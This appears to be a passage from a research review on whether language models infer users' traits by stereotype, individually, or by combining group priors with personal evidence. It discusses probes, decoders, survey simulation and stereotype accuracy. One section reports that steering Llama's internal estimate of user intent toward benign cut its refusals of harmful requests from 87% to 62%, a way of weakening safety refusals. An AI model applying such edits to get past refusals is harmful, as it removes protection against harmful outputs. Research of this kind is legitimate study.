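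Results from real conversations are even harder to reconcile with the position. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salary, benefits, law, politics and health to the end of conversations that paid participants had held with chatbots. The statistically significant differences in recommended salary between the most distinct groups averaged only $342, but recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The conversation's topic was the best predictor of the recommended salary. Luxury travel raised it, while job hunting and tight budgets lowered it. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a large recent model, to infer seven attributes of the participants. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two, gender and English proficiency.

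Kimi's errors mean it could still be looking up a stereotype. It guessed "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often, much as the gender probe in the blog post defaulted to male. If a model assigns nearly everyone to the same default group, its answers will hardly differ between the real groups even though it is using a stereotype. But a shared default can't explain why a conversation about luxury hotels leads to a higher salary.

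The stereotype account can be revised to say that the model relies on associations in text without first assigning the user to a group. A mention of luxury hotels would shift the answer toward whatever tends to accompany luxury hotels in text, and the model would not need to estimate who is asking. This revision is better than counting "people who discuss luxury hotels" as a group, which also fits the data but turns almost any fact about a person into a category. The associations can still affect groups unequally. Younger participants discussed job hunting more often, which helps explain why their recommended salaries were slightly lower. Under the revised account, the model's answer is still generic and no closer to individualized modeling, even though it isn't about a group.

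### Coarse cues and better evidence

Anyone who knows only that a stranger is a nurse should guess that the stranger is probably a woman. A sensible observer with little information could therefore produce the correlations with employment statistics that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report. The equation at the start of the section has the same problem, because an ideal reasoner would also follow it if the cue revealed nothing relevant beyond the person's group. Evidence from names and jobs alone can't distinguish a model that looks up stereotypes from one that would drop them as soon as it learned more.

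The lookup position therefore needs evidence that the estimate stays coarse when something better is available. Let $e$ be a further fact about the user. Under lookup,

$$P(y \mid c, e) = \sum_g P(g \mid c, e)\,P(y \mid g),$$

so the new fact can change the answer only by changing the odds of each group. The most telling facts are those that say a lot about the person and nothing about the group. If a user correctly debugs a difficult program in front of the model, lookup by gender predicts that its estimate of their skill will hardly move, since the debugging doesn't reveal whether they are a man or a woman. Individualized modeling predicts that the estimate will rise and that gender will cease to matter. Gemma's treatment of the man who designs clothes is one piece of evidence for coarseness, and answers that drift toward a group average would be another if the model knew enough about the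 person to do better.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) applies a version of this test to expertise. Its prompts end with a user's demographic group, alone or with a profession that bears on the question. The expertise that the models encoded still differed significantly between demographic groups within particular occupations, even though knowing the profession ought to make race and gender irrelevant. This is better evidence for the position than anything from names or hobbies. But a profession is still a category, and its members vary a great deal in what they know. A harder test would involve a user who demonstrates their knowledge in the conversation.

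## The case that models represent the particular person

Next-word prediction also supports the view that models represent the particular person, because what someone writes next depends on what they believe and want. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else the author believes, and no demographic group typically believes that rutabagas are sentient.

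The argument from prediction has four steps. The first three follow Andreas, and the fourth extends them from writers to users.

1. A writer's words depend on the writer's beliefs and goals. In Andreas's notation, a writer has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and produces an utterance $U$:
$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p(I \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p(U \mid I)$$
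2. The model sees only the words, but earlier words carry information about the beliefs and goals that will shape later ones.
3. Training lowers the model's average surprisal, so it favours a model that infers those beliefs and goals. The gain is largest for writers who depart from their group.
4. A user is also a writer, so the same ability lets the model infer the beliefs and goals of the person it is talking to.

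Andreas tested the second and third steps with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even though the sets contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for the first type, 89% of what it wrote fitted that type. The network had learned to infer something about the author and use it. But the encyclopedia had only three types of author, so this is also a clear example of a model assigning a writer to a group.

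In a 2017 experiment that Andreas reviews, Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million real Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting its value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. A reviewer's opinion of a pair of trousers doesn't follow from their age or gender, so the neuron represents something closer to individual content, although only as positive or negative.

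The fourth step needs an extra premise, because a chatbot answers the user's message rather than continuing it. Developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and answers that suit the rater score better. This training rewards a model for estimating what its user is like, but only in as much detail as improves its ratings.

### Whether training rewards fine distinctions

For a writer $z$ in group $g$, a model that knows the writer has lower average surprisal than one that knows only the group. The difference per word is

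$$\Delta(z) = \sum_w P(w \mid z)\,\ln\frac{P(w \mid z)}{P(w \mid g)},$$

which is zero for a perfectly typical writer. Suppose that members of a group, choosing between two words, pick the first 80% of the time. For a member who picks it 90% of the time, the gain is about 0.04. For one who picks it 10% of the time, it is about 1.15, roughly 30 times as much. This supports the third step, but training averages over all writers. If one writer in a thousand is that unusual, such writers add only about 0.001 to the average gain. The model also has to infer who the writer is from the text so far, so it can't collect the whole gain.

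Some evidence suggests that knowing the author helps a model predict text. *Large Human Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier model that was given a learned representation of each author and improved perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) by 10 points on news and scientific text. Ordinary training provides no such representation and processes shuffled documents independently, so a model can benefit from a writer's quirks only within a single document.

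In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a person's earlier texts along with a new one and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations. The earlier texts helped the classifier predict the author's age and occupation, but made it slightly worse at all six tasks about the new text itself, such as predicting how many stars a reviewer gave a film. The team then trained the model further on documents grouped by author. With the earlier texts, this model scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher on all six tasks than the original model had without them, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant. The original model evidently used a person's history more readily to infer group attributes than to interpret that person's next opinion.

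Training a model on individual users may not work better than training it on group attributes. In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained models with group attributes, individual users or both, and found that no single approach was best across the five tasks.

Whether a network learns to estimate a new case or to choose among cases it has stored can depend on how many cases it saw in training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, on sequences of coloured balls drawn from urns. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if every new sequence came from one of them, while networks trained on many estimated the new urn's contents from the draws.

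The two strategies can give very different predictions. Suppose a network has learned the proportions of two urns, one 80% red and one 30% red, and receives draws from a third that is half red. After 5 reds in 10 draws, a predictor that chooses between the known urns gives red a probability of 0.40 on the next draw. After 50 reds in 100 draws, it assigns almost all its probability to the second urn, and its prediction worsens to 0.30. A predictor that estimates the new urn's proportion of red directly predicts 0.50 both times.

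If urns stand for writers, this supports individualized modeling, because real training text has very many writers and storing them all would add a lot of complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues explain their results by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar shift in a simpler system, whose errors on new tasks grew during training with 10 training tasks but fell steadily with 100.

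Two findings weaken the support for this analogy. For intermediate numbers of urns, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks first learned the general strategy and then lost it with further training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), an ideal predictor that chose among 128 memorized sources was close to its best after about 100 symbols, while one that estimated the source from scratch needed about 10,000 to match it. Most users write far less than that in a conversation. People also cluster into groups, unlike the urns in these experiments, so a stored type is a better first guess for them. Training on prediction makes individual estimates worth learning, but it doesn't guarantee that a model forms one from a few messages.

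### What a decoder recovers about the user

To show that models form such estimates, researchers need to look inside them with a tool that can return more than a group label. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, built a decoder that answers questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) had introduced the general method, and *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to user models.

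The researchers needed to measure what a model assumed about its user without asking it directly. They used *revealed beliefs*, which they inferred from the model's answers to questions that depend on a given user attribute. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, the answer reveals a belief about where the user lives. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged which value of the attribute each answer assumed, and the researchers averaged these judgments over several answers.

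The training data covered 80 attributes. In each example, the system prompt revealed something about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, and the user asked a question to which it was relevant, such as how many calories to eat. The team kept an example only if the model's answer fitted the attribute, and did so better than its answer with an empty system prompt. Without this second check, a model that answers as if every user were American would appear to have inferred the nationality of American users. The decoder began as a copy of the model under study. It received the activations from the user's message, but not those from the system prompt, and learned to answer questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

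The researchers then tested the decoder on real conversations with people who had reported their gender. For Llama 3.1 8B, it named the person's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, which was better than a linear probe trained on people's actual genders. The decoder recovers the model's belief about the user, which can be wrong, as with the man on the dashboard who kept getting suggestions for dresses.

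The decoder's readings are also partly connected to the model's behaviour. When the researchers adjusted the activations until the decoder's answer changed, the model's answer usually changed too, provided the decoder read all the layers. In a separate test, they raised the activity of 14 neurons associated with France. This made both the model and the decoder more likely to give the user's country as France, although the decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind.

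These results are weaker evidence about individuals than the open-ended format suggests. The tests asked the decoder to pick one value from a list, such as a gender, a country or an occupation. For one test set, the researchers asked language models to write deliberately stereotypical self-descriptions, including one by someone who can't start the day without kimchi stew. They then discarded any description from which the model didn't infer the intended group, so an atypical Korean had little chance of appearing in the data. However, the researchers count knowledge of a particular fact as a possible attribute, so a decoder like this could be asked what a particular user believes about a particular thing.

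The decoder may also be making the inference itself. If the activations only encode that the text mentions kimchi, a decoder with information about food could still output "South Korea". Viegas (2024) raised a similar worry about probes in a talk on user models. A probe that labels the writer of "I own a Rolls-Royce" as wealthy may be detecting an attribute of the words rather than the person. The neuron edits make this less likely for country, but the team had no comparable test for most attributes.

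### Reading and rewriting the user state

Holmov and colleagues' method, Belief Self-Distillation, is designed to find a compact user state that researchers can read and edit. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and leaves the weights of both unchanged.

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including income, emotional state and intent. The researchers record the probability of each option.
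2. A matrix $A$ compresses the teacher's activations at the end of the conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128: $v = A h_{\text{teacher}}$.
3. The student receives the question but not the conversation. A second matrix $B$ adds the compressed state to its activations: $h'_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + Bv$.
4. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the student's answers match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

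All of the student's information about the user has to pass through $v$. Probes on its 128 numbers did nearly as well as probes on the full activations, scoring within 0.04 of them. To change an attribute such as gender, the researchers computed the average $v$ for male and for female users and added the difference through $B$. Ordinary steering does the same with the full activations. The table shows how often each method changed the model's answer about the user.

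| Model | Compact state | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage is large for Llama and smaller for Qwen, which changed over a quarter of its answers even when the push was random. Part of the advantage is also expected, because Holmov and colleagues trained $B$ to influence answers to these same questions.

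The refusal experiment is a better test because it measures a separate outcome, whether Llama refuses a request. Shifting Llama's estimate of the user's intent toward benign cut refusals of the same harmful requests to 62%, while random shifts and a shift in its estimate of the user's gender left them at 87%. Without steering, a user's position along the intent direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse.

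It is less certain that this direction encodes the person. Over half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts, so most of the users the model labelled adversarial had probably asked for something harmful. The difference between the two averages may therefore include the harmfulness of the request. If so, the edit would partly make the model treat the *request* as harmless. The comparison with gender doesn't rule this out. A better control would separate the user's intent from the harmfulness of the request by including hostile users who ask harmless questions and well-meaning users who ask dangerous ones.

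### Causal use and individual content

Even if the direction encodes the user's intent, "malicious user" could be a type, as could "expert". A model might sort users into such types and treat each user as typical of their type, which would be stereotype lookup with categories other than age or gender. Editing the type would change the answer in that case too, so causal evidence alone can't show that the model represents the particular person.

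Individual content requires a further comparison. Take two users, $u_1$ and $u_2$, who belong to all the same types but have said different things about themselves, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the model's states for them. The states have individual content that the model uses if

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(v = v_1)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(v = v_2))$$

and each answer suits the user it came from. For example, both might be expert programmers, one of whom has never used a database. A model with only the type would skip the explanation of databases for both.

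One could reply that enough types amount to an individual. Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes allow about 2.8 million combinations, and any single belief can be redescribed as a type, such as "people who believe this". In Brewer's distinction, a category, unlike a personal attribute, implies whatever is typical of its members. "Malicious" looks more like a category by this standard. In all three models, the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical). An edit that makes the model represent a user as benign therefore tends to make it represent them as trusting and easygoing too, although plenty of well-meaning people distrust AI. The adversarial prompts all came from a single collection, which may have exaggerated the similarity.

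Holmov and colleagues also report that the compact states cluster tightly around a default user, which leaves about 20% that is "user-specific". That figure measures how far users differ from the average user. It doesn't estimate how much is unique to each person, because two women with the same income and politics could share all of it.

The clearest evidence that models represent the particular person comes from famous users. Zhong and colleagues gave each well-known AI researcher in their study an invented "twin" with the same employer and an unknown name. The twins shifted Claude's answers in the same direction as the real researchers did, but by less. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 percentage points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the spread for ordinary users. Claude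 treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often than average, and Emily Bender's 14 points more often. The type of person probably explains some of this, because AI safety researchers took the top five places for overall effect. But type can't easily explain why Askell ranked first for Claude and 45th for another model, GLM-5.2.

But Claude had learned about these people from its training text, and very few users are well known enough for that. For everyone else, any details specific to the person have to come from what they reveal in the conversation. Interview transcripts improve models' predictions of real people's answers, and models can internally track what the characters in a story believe, but neither the interviewees nor the characters are the user.

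## The case that group and personal evidence form one estimate

A third position combines the two readings by holding that a language model starts with an estimate based on the user's group and moves away from it as it gets information about the individual. Stereotype lookup and individualized modeling are then two ends of one scale, and a model's place on it depends largely on how much the user has revealed.

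### How much weight the person gets

Suppose programming skill runs from 0 to 100. In the user's group it averages $m$ and varies from member to member with variance $t^2$. Each thing the user does, such as fixing a bug, is a noisy reading of their skill, with noise variance $s^2$. After $n$ readings that average $x$, the best estimate is

$$m + w(x - m), \qquad w = \frac{n t^2}{n t^2 + s^2}.$$

The weight $w$ comes from counting each source in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The group prior has precision $1/t^2$ and the average of $n$ readings has precision $n/s^2$, so the readings' share of the total is $w$. (This assumes independent readings and bell-shaped distributions.)

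The table uses $m = 40$, $x = 80$, $t^2 = 100$ and $s^2 = 400$. The last three columns give each estimation method's average squared error across the group's members.

| Readings | Weight $w$ | Estimate | Error, group average only | Error, personal readings only | Error, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 | no estimate | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 48 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
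| 16 | 0.8 | 72 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

A pure lookup stays at 40 however long the conversation lasts, as if all members of the group were identical ($t^2 = 0$). A purely individual estimate jumps to 80 after one reading, as if $t^2$ were infinite. On average, the combination is more accurate than either whenever there is any personal evidence, which is the main argument for the third position. If training on prediction rewards a model for inferring what is distinctive about a writer, it also rewards the model for relying on the group while it has little personal evidence, though a network may still fail to learn how to weight the two.

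The noise variance $s^2$ captures what psychologists call diagnosticity. A fact that settles the question has an $s^2$ close to zero, so one such fact should be enough. When a user says he is a man, that is nearly noiseless evidence of his gender, and a hobby should hardly change the estimate. Gemma's treatment of the man who designs clothes is therefore not a sensible use of a group prior.

For answers that aren't numbers, the same idea changes one term of the lookup equation. With $c$ as the cue to the group and $e$ as a further fact about the user,

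$$P(y \mid c, e) = \sum_g P(g \mid c, e)\,P(y \mid g, e).$$

The last factor now contains $e$, so the new fact can also distinguish between members of the same group.

Engineers already build estimators of this kind around language models, for the "cold start" problem of serving a user with no history. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) starts with a probability distribution over the user's preferences and revises it by Bayes' rule after each choice the user makes. Before the first choice, everything the system assumes about the user comes from the prior. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) uses personas simulated by a language model as the prior and picks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty the most. One version of the system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) sorts users into $K$ types. After an answer $v$, the probability $\pi_k$ of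 type $k$ becomes

$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k\,P(v \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(v \mid j)}.$$

This version updates correctly but can only return a mixture of its types, so it is closer to lookup with many fine-grained groups. These systems show the approach is workable, but the updating happens in code outside the language model, so they aren't evidence that a model does the same thing internally.

### What a good estimator looks like in an experiment

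The third position changes how to read several common findings, because a sensible estimator can look like a stereotyping one.

With no personal evidence, $w$ is zero, so a predictor that has only a demographic profile should return something close to the group average. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories a day and the other 2,200, whom no predictor could tell apart because their profiles are identical. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that in many tasks where people label text, demographic attributes like these explain less than 10% of the variation in the labels.

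A model's failure to predict individuals from profiles is therefore not evidence of lookup. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same profile. On American social attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model only matched it. That is roughly what the third position predicts, although a simple statistical model reached 62.2% from the same profiles. On values questions from 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Sensible reliance on group averages can't explain this, because the table relies on them too, so the models must have had the wrong averages or used them badly.

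Answers based on group averages also vary with demographics far more than people's answers do. The share of variation that a group explains is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}.$$

Suppose two groups of equal size average 40 and 60, and each has a within-group variance of 100. The variance between the groups is also 100, so group membership explains half the variation among people. A predictor that returns 40 for everyone in one group and 60 for everyone in the other estimates the gap between the groups correctly, but membership explains all the variation in its answers.

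Real models show a similar inflation. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models that Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that party identification explains 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in simulated answers as in human ones.

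The use of averages explains only part of this. For their two open-weight models, Bang and colleagues sampled answers according to the probability the model gave each one. A model with accurate probabilities would then have reproduced the human spread within each party and the human gap between the parties. Instead, the standard deviation within parties was 9 to 44% too small, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 1.8 times as large as in people. Correlations between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 3.2 times as strong as in people. Because these models exaggerate group patterns, even perfect weighting of personal evidence would start from an inaccurate estimate of the group.

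Returning a single answer also exaggerates agreement within groups and differences between them. If 55% of a group would say yes and 45% would say no, a model that always gives the most likely answer makes the group look unanimous. If a second group splits 45 to 55, the two groups appear to disagree completely, although they differ by only ten points. Still, always giving the most likely answer is more accurate than drawing answers at random in the correct proportions, since it is right 55% of the time rather than 50.5%.

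Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked their models both for single answers and for the probability of every option. They measured the distance from the human distribution on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On the American questions, the distance was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and only 0.011 to 0.023 for stated probabilities. Demographics still explained too much of the variation when the models gave probabilities, so the rounding of close splits doesn't fully explain the excess. A good match can also be ambiguous. Doudkin, cited in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), argues that agreement with published survey totals doesn't show whether a model simulates respondents or estimates the population directly.

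### Tests that vary the personal evidence

A profile alone can't distinguish between the positions, so a decisive test has to vary how much information about the person the model receives. It should also elicit probabilities, because new information could lower the model's probability for an answer from 90% to 60%, a large change, without changing which answer it gives.

One such test compares two users who show the same skill but belong to different groups. If both users' readings average 80 and the variances are the ones used above, the estimates should be as follows.

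| Readings | User from a group averaging 40 | User from a group averaging 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 1 | 48 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 16 | 72 | 76 | 4 |

The gap stays at 20 under pure lookup, vanishes after the first reading under purely individual modeling, and declines gradually under the third position. Almost any weight after one reading would be consistent with the third position, because the experimenter doesn't know what variances the model assumes. But if that weight is 0.2, the formula fixes the weight after $n$ readings at $n/(n+4)$. Models do depart from Bayes' rule over a conversation, and these predictions make the departures measurable.

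The formula is less reliable at the far end of the table, because fewer than one in 5,000 members of the first group would average 80 over sixteen readings. A good estimator would treat such an average as evidence that either the group assignment or the assumptions about the group are wrong. This step resembles the recategorization stage in Fiske and Neuberg's model.

### Whether the group averages are accurate

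A good estimator also needs the right $m$. If $m$ for the first group is set to 20 when the true average is 40, the estimate after one reading is 32 instead of 48. After sixteen readings it is 68 instead of 72. An inaccurate stereotype therefore distorts the estimate most when the model has little evidence about the person.

Psychologists disagree about how accurate stereotypes are. The best-known defender of their accuracy is Jussim, in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*. He relies on studies, more than 50 by his count, that ask people what proportion of a group has some attribute and compare the answers with a criterion such as census data. Nearly all the correlations with the criterion exceed .50 when researchers average many people's beliefs, and about half do when they test each person's beliefs separately. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology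 are that large. Jussim acknowledges two exceptions. Stereotypes of national character often fail to match personality tests, and political stereotypes generally exaggerate real differences.

The comparison with other effects is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging over many people removes their individual errors and raises the correlation. A high correlation also shows only that people rank groups or attributes roughly correctly. They can still misjudge the size of the differences, as they do with political parties.

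Bian and Cimpian also challenge the claim. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "30% of the group does this", from generic ones, such as "ducks lay eggs". People accept a generic statement even when it is false of most members. For example, they agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, though few mosquitoes do. This becomes a problem when someone hears such a statement and applies it. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, describe an earlier finding about invented animals. People accepted a statement like "Morseths have silver fur" when as few as 10% of the animals had it, but took the same statement to mean that nearly all of them did.

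Jussim replies that his critics offer no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He argues that if people had no statistical grasp of groups, their estimates would be unrelated to the facts, and the studies show that they are related. This is a good answer to the charge that stereotypes are mostly false, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. The accuracy studies mostly test $m$, whereas someone who takes a generic to cover nearly everyone underestimates $t^2$, the variation within the group. A perceiver who has the right average but assumes half the true standard deviation needs four times as many readings to move equally far from the group average.

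Whether stereotypes help people judge individuals is a separate question. Jussim proposes a "Stereotype Rationality Hypothesis" that people largely rely on stereotypes when doing so is likely to make them more accurate, and prefer relevant personal information when they have it. He says that the few studies on whether relying on a stereotype improves judgments of individuals mostly find that it does, but that there are too few to support a general conclusion. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) still list when and how a stereotype makes such judgments more accurate as an open question.

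A language model's group averages may still be inaccurate, because the model learns them from text and not from contact with people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents correctly predicted which questions groups would answer differently, and in which direction, on three of four demographic dimensions. But they predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations, when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

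### The moral objection

Even an accurate group average may be the wrong thing to use. In the test with two groups, two users with identical records get different estimates. Wainer (2000) illustrates this with Truman Kelley's equation for test scores, which has the same form as the one above and pulls each person's estimate toward their group's mean. With the numbers above, a user from the higher group gets an estimate of 64 after one reading of 80, while a user from the lower group needs six readings averaging 80 to reach the same estimate. The second user needs more readings because of how other people perform, and better data on the groups wouldn't change that.

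Many people share this objection, but they don't apply it consistently. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, told participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. The man is statistically somewhat more likely to be a doctor, because most doctors are men and some nurses perform minor surgery. Asked which was more likely to be a doctor, 93% of participants said they were equally likely. They rated a stranger as unfair and unintelligent for choosing the man. In a later experiment, participants could share 30 cents with the stranger. They gave an average of 4 cents to one who chose the man and 10 cents to one who judged the two equally likely to be doctors.

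Cao and colleagues then asked other participants to estimate, as a percentage, the chance that a person was the doctor and not the nurse, before and after learning that the person had performed surgery. The researchers also used Bayes' rule to compute what each participant should have concluded from that participant's own assumptions.

| Person who performed surgery | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Bayes' rule |
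|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 69% | 86% | 88% |
| Woman | 30% | 78% | 72% |

On average, participants combined group and personal evidence much as the third position describes, and the surgery closed most of the gap between the man and the woman. In a final experiment, the same people made both kinds of judgment, and even those who criticized the stranger most harshly thought a man who had talked to air traffic control was more likely to be the pilot than a woman who had done the same.

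This inconsistency doesn't refute the objection, since people can be right about a norm and fail to follow it. The researchers also suggest that participants may have been judging the stranger's character, reasoning that someone who says such a thing is more likely to be sexist than to be thinking statistically. Participants evidently object to only some uses of group statistics. When the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, at least a third of them agreed that the man was more likely to hold it, and they rated the stranger close to neutral.

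If the objection is right, a language model could estimate a user's traits as accurately as the evidence allows and still treat the user unfairly. This conflict between accuracy and fairness is greatest when there is little personal evidence. It disappears when the evidence settles the matter, as performing surgery would prove that someone was a doctor if only doctors could perform surgery. A chatbot can also ask the user questions, and each informative answer reduces its expected error and the weight it should give to group evidence.

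## Whether facts about the person override the stereotype

When a fact about a person contradicts a stereotype about their group, stereotype lookup and individualized modeling predict different answers. Some researchers create this conflict with users who state one identity and then discuss topics typical of another. Others ask the model to judge someone other than the user, such as a job applicant, and vary that person's group and qualifications separately.

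### Users who contradict a stereotype

The man who designs clothes is one of the simulated users in 14,000 conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues built from templates. Each user gives an introduction, then asks for advice over six rounds, each about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. Some users state their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status in the introduction, and others don't. Some then bring up neutral things, such as bread or watching movies, while others bring up things associated with a group, such as miso soup or beer. The researchers took most of these associations from 141 social science articles. In 7,500 of the conversations, the topics are associated with a different group from the one the user stated.

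The team ran the conversations on three open-weight models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They applied four measures after the introduction and again after one, three and six rounds. The measures were a linear probe, surprisal, a direct question about the attribute, and five indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user.

When users stated no identity, the topics had large but uneven effects across models. The probe reading of "Asian" rose from 7.4% to 98.8% for Gemma and from 0 to 24.6% for Llama, but stayed at 0 for OLMo. Surprisal agreed with the probe for Gemma, with "Asian" becoming the word with the lowest surprisal in 98.4% of conversations, up from 0.8%. For Llama, that figure reached only 0.8%, although the share of its indirect answers that mentioned an Asian identity rose from 2.1% to 25.8%.

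A stated identity weakened the effect of the topics but didn't remove it. The table gives some results after six rounds. In cells with two numbers, the first is for neutral topics and the second is for topics that clash with the stated identity.

| Model | User introduced as | Topics typical of | Probe reads the stated group | Probe reads the topics' group (clash) | Direct answer names the stated group |
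|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | a man | women | 100% → 56% | 41% | 13% → 7% |
| Gemma | a woman | men | 99% → 69% | 29% | 8% → 4% |
| Gemma | a Black person | Hispanic people | 100% → 24% | 74% | 72% → 18% |
| Gemma | a Black person | White people | 100% → 97% | 3% | 72% → 34% |
| Llama | a man | women | 93% → 61% | 29% | 87% → 81% |
| Llama | a woman | men | 91% → 55% | 39% | 95% → 98% |

Gender stereotypes caused some errors in all three models and were the main problem for Llama and OLMo. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's largest errors concerned race. The effect of racial stereotypes varied by model and by stereotype. Topics stereotypically associated with White people hardly affected how Gemma classified Black users, but topics associated with Hispanic people led to misclassification in three out of four conversations. Llama's probe classified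 Black users as Black at least 99% of the time, whatever the topic.

The answers changed much less than the probe readings. When asked directly, neither Gemma nor Llama switched to the group that the topics suggested. Gemma often stopped naming the user's race, but probably not because the topics had erased it, since this also happened with topics typical of White people, when the probe still read 97% of the users correctly. Indirect questions led to a few real errors. After women's topics, Gemma referred to 8.6% of the men as women, up from 0.6% after neutral topics. The share of answers that treated non-binary users as men rose from 3.1% to 23.4% when those users talked about men's topics.

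Could a sensible estimator have changed its mind too? Suppose that the sentence "I'm a man" is 1,000 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman, and that each of the six topics is twice as common among women. The topics then divide the odds by $2^6 = 64$, which leaves

$$\frac{1000}{64} \approx 15.6,$$

or a 94% probability that the user is a man. An estimator with those assumptions would choose "male" in every conversation, whereas Gemma's probe did so in 56%. Each topic would have to be more than three times as common among women to tip the balance. A few hobbies may be that lopsided, but six such topics from one person are not independent pieces of evidence, so the real case for changing one's mind is weaker than this calculation suggests. The third position therefore doesn't excuse these errors.

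### How far to trust the probe readings

The researchers trained their probes only on introductions. The probes distinguished "Hello, I'm a woman" from "Hello, how are you?" perfectly, but they were then applied to conversations about food and hobbies, where Gemma's probes did poorly. After six rounds of neutral topics with users who had not stated their gender or age, the correct output was "no information", but the gender probe chose male or female about 96% of the time and the age probe classified every user as a child. Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit cues transferred badly to natural conversations. They suggest that synthetic cues may produce different internal representations from those produced by ordinary conversation.

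The two internal measures can also contradict each other, so at least one of them is a poor measure of what Llama encodes about the user. For users who introduced themselves as Asian and then talked about Hispanic topics, Llama's probe was right 99% of the time, but "Asian" was the most expected word by surprisal in only 16.4% of the same conversations.

Steering gives some evidence that the probes capture something real. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added the probe's direction for the stated group to the activations, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of the clashing conversations, and the models named it more often in their answers. But steering toward "no information" in conversations without a stated identity generally made the indirect answers mention the stereotyped group more often. The probe had evidently learned to recognize an uninformative greeting rather than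 the absence of a stereotype.

All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the stereotypes are mostly American. The conversations are also unnatural, because few people mention six things in a row that are typical of one group. The count of indirect answers included only explicit mentions of a group. A festival story full of K-pop that never used the word "Korean" or "Asian" would not have counted, so the count may underestimate how much the topics influenced the answers.

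### A change of user and an unusual preference

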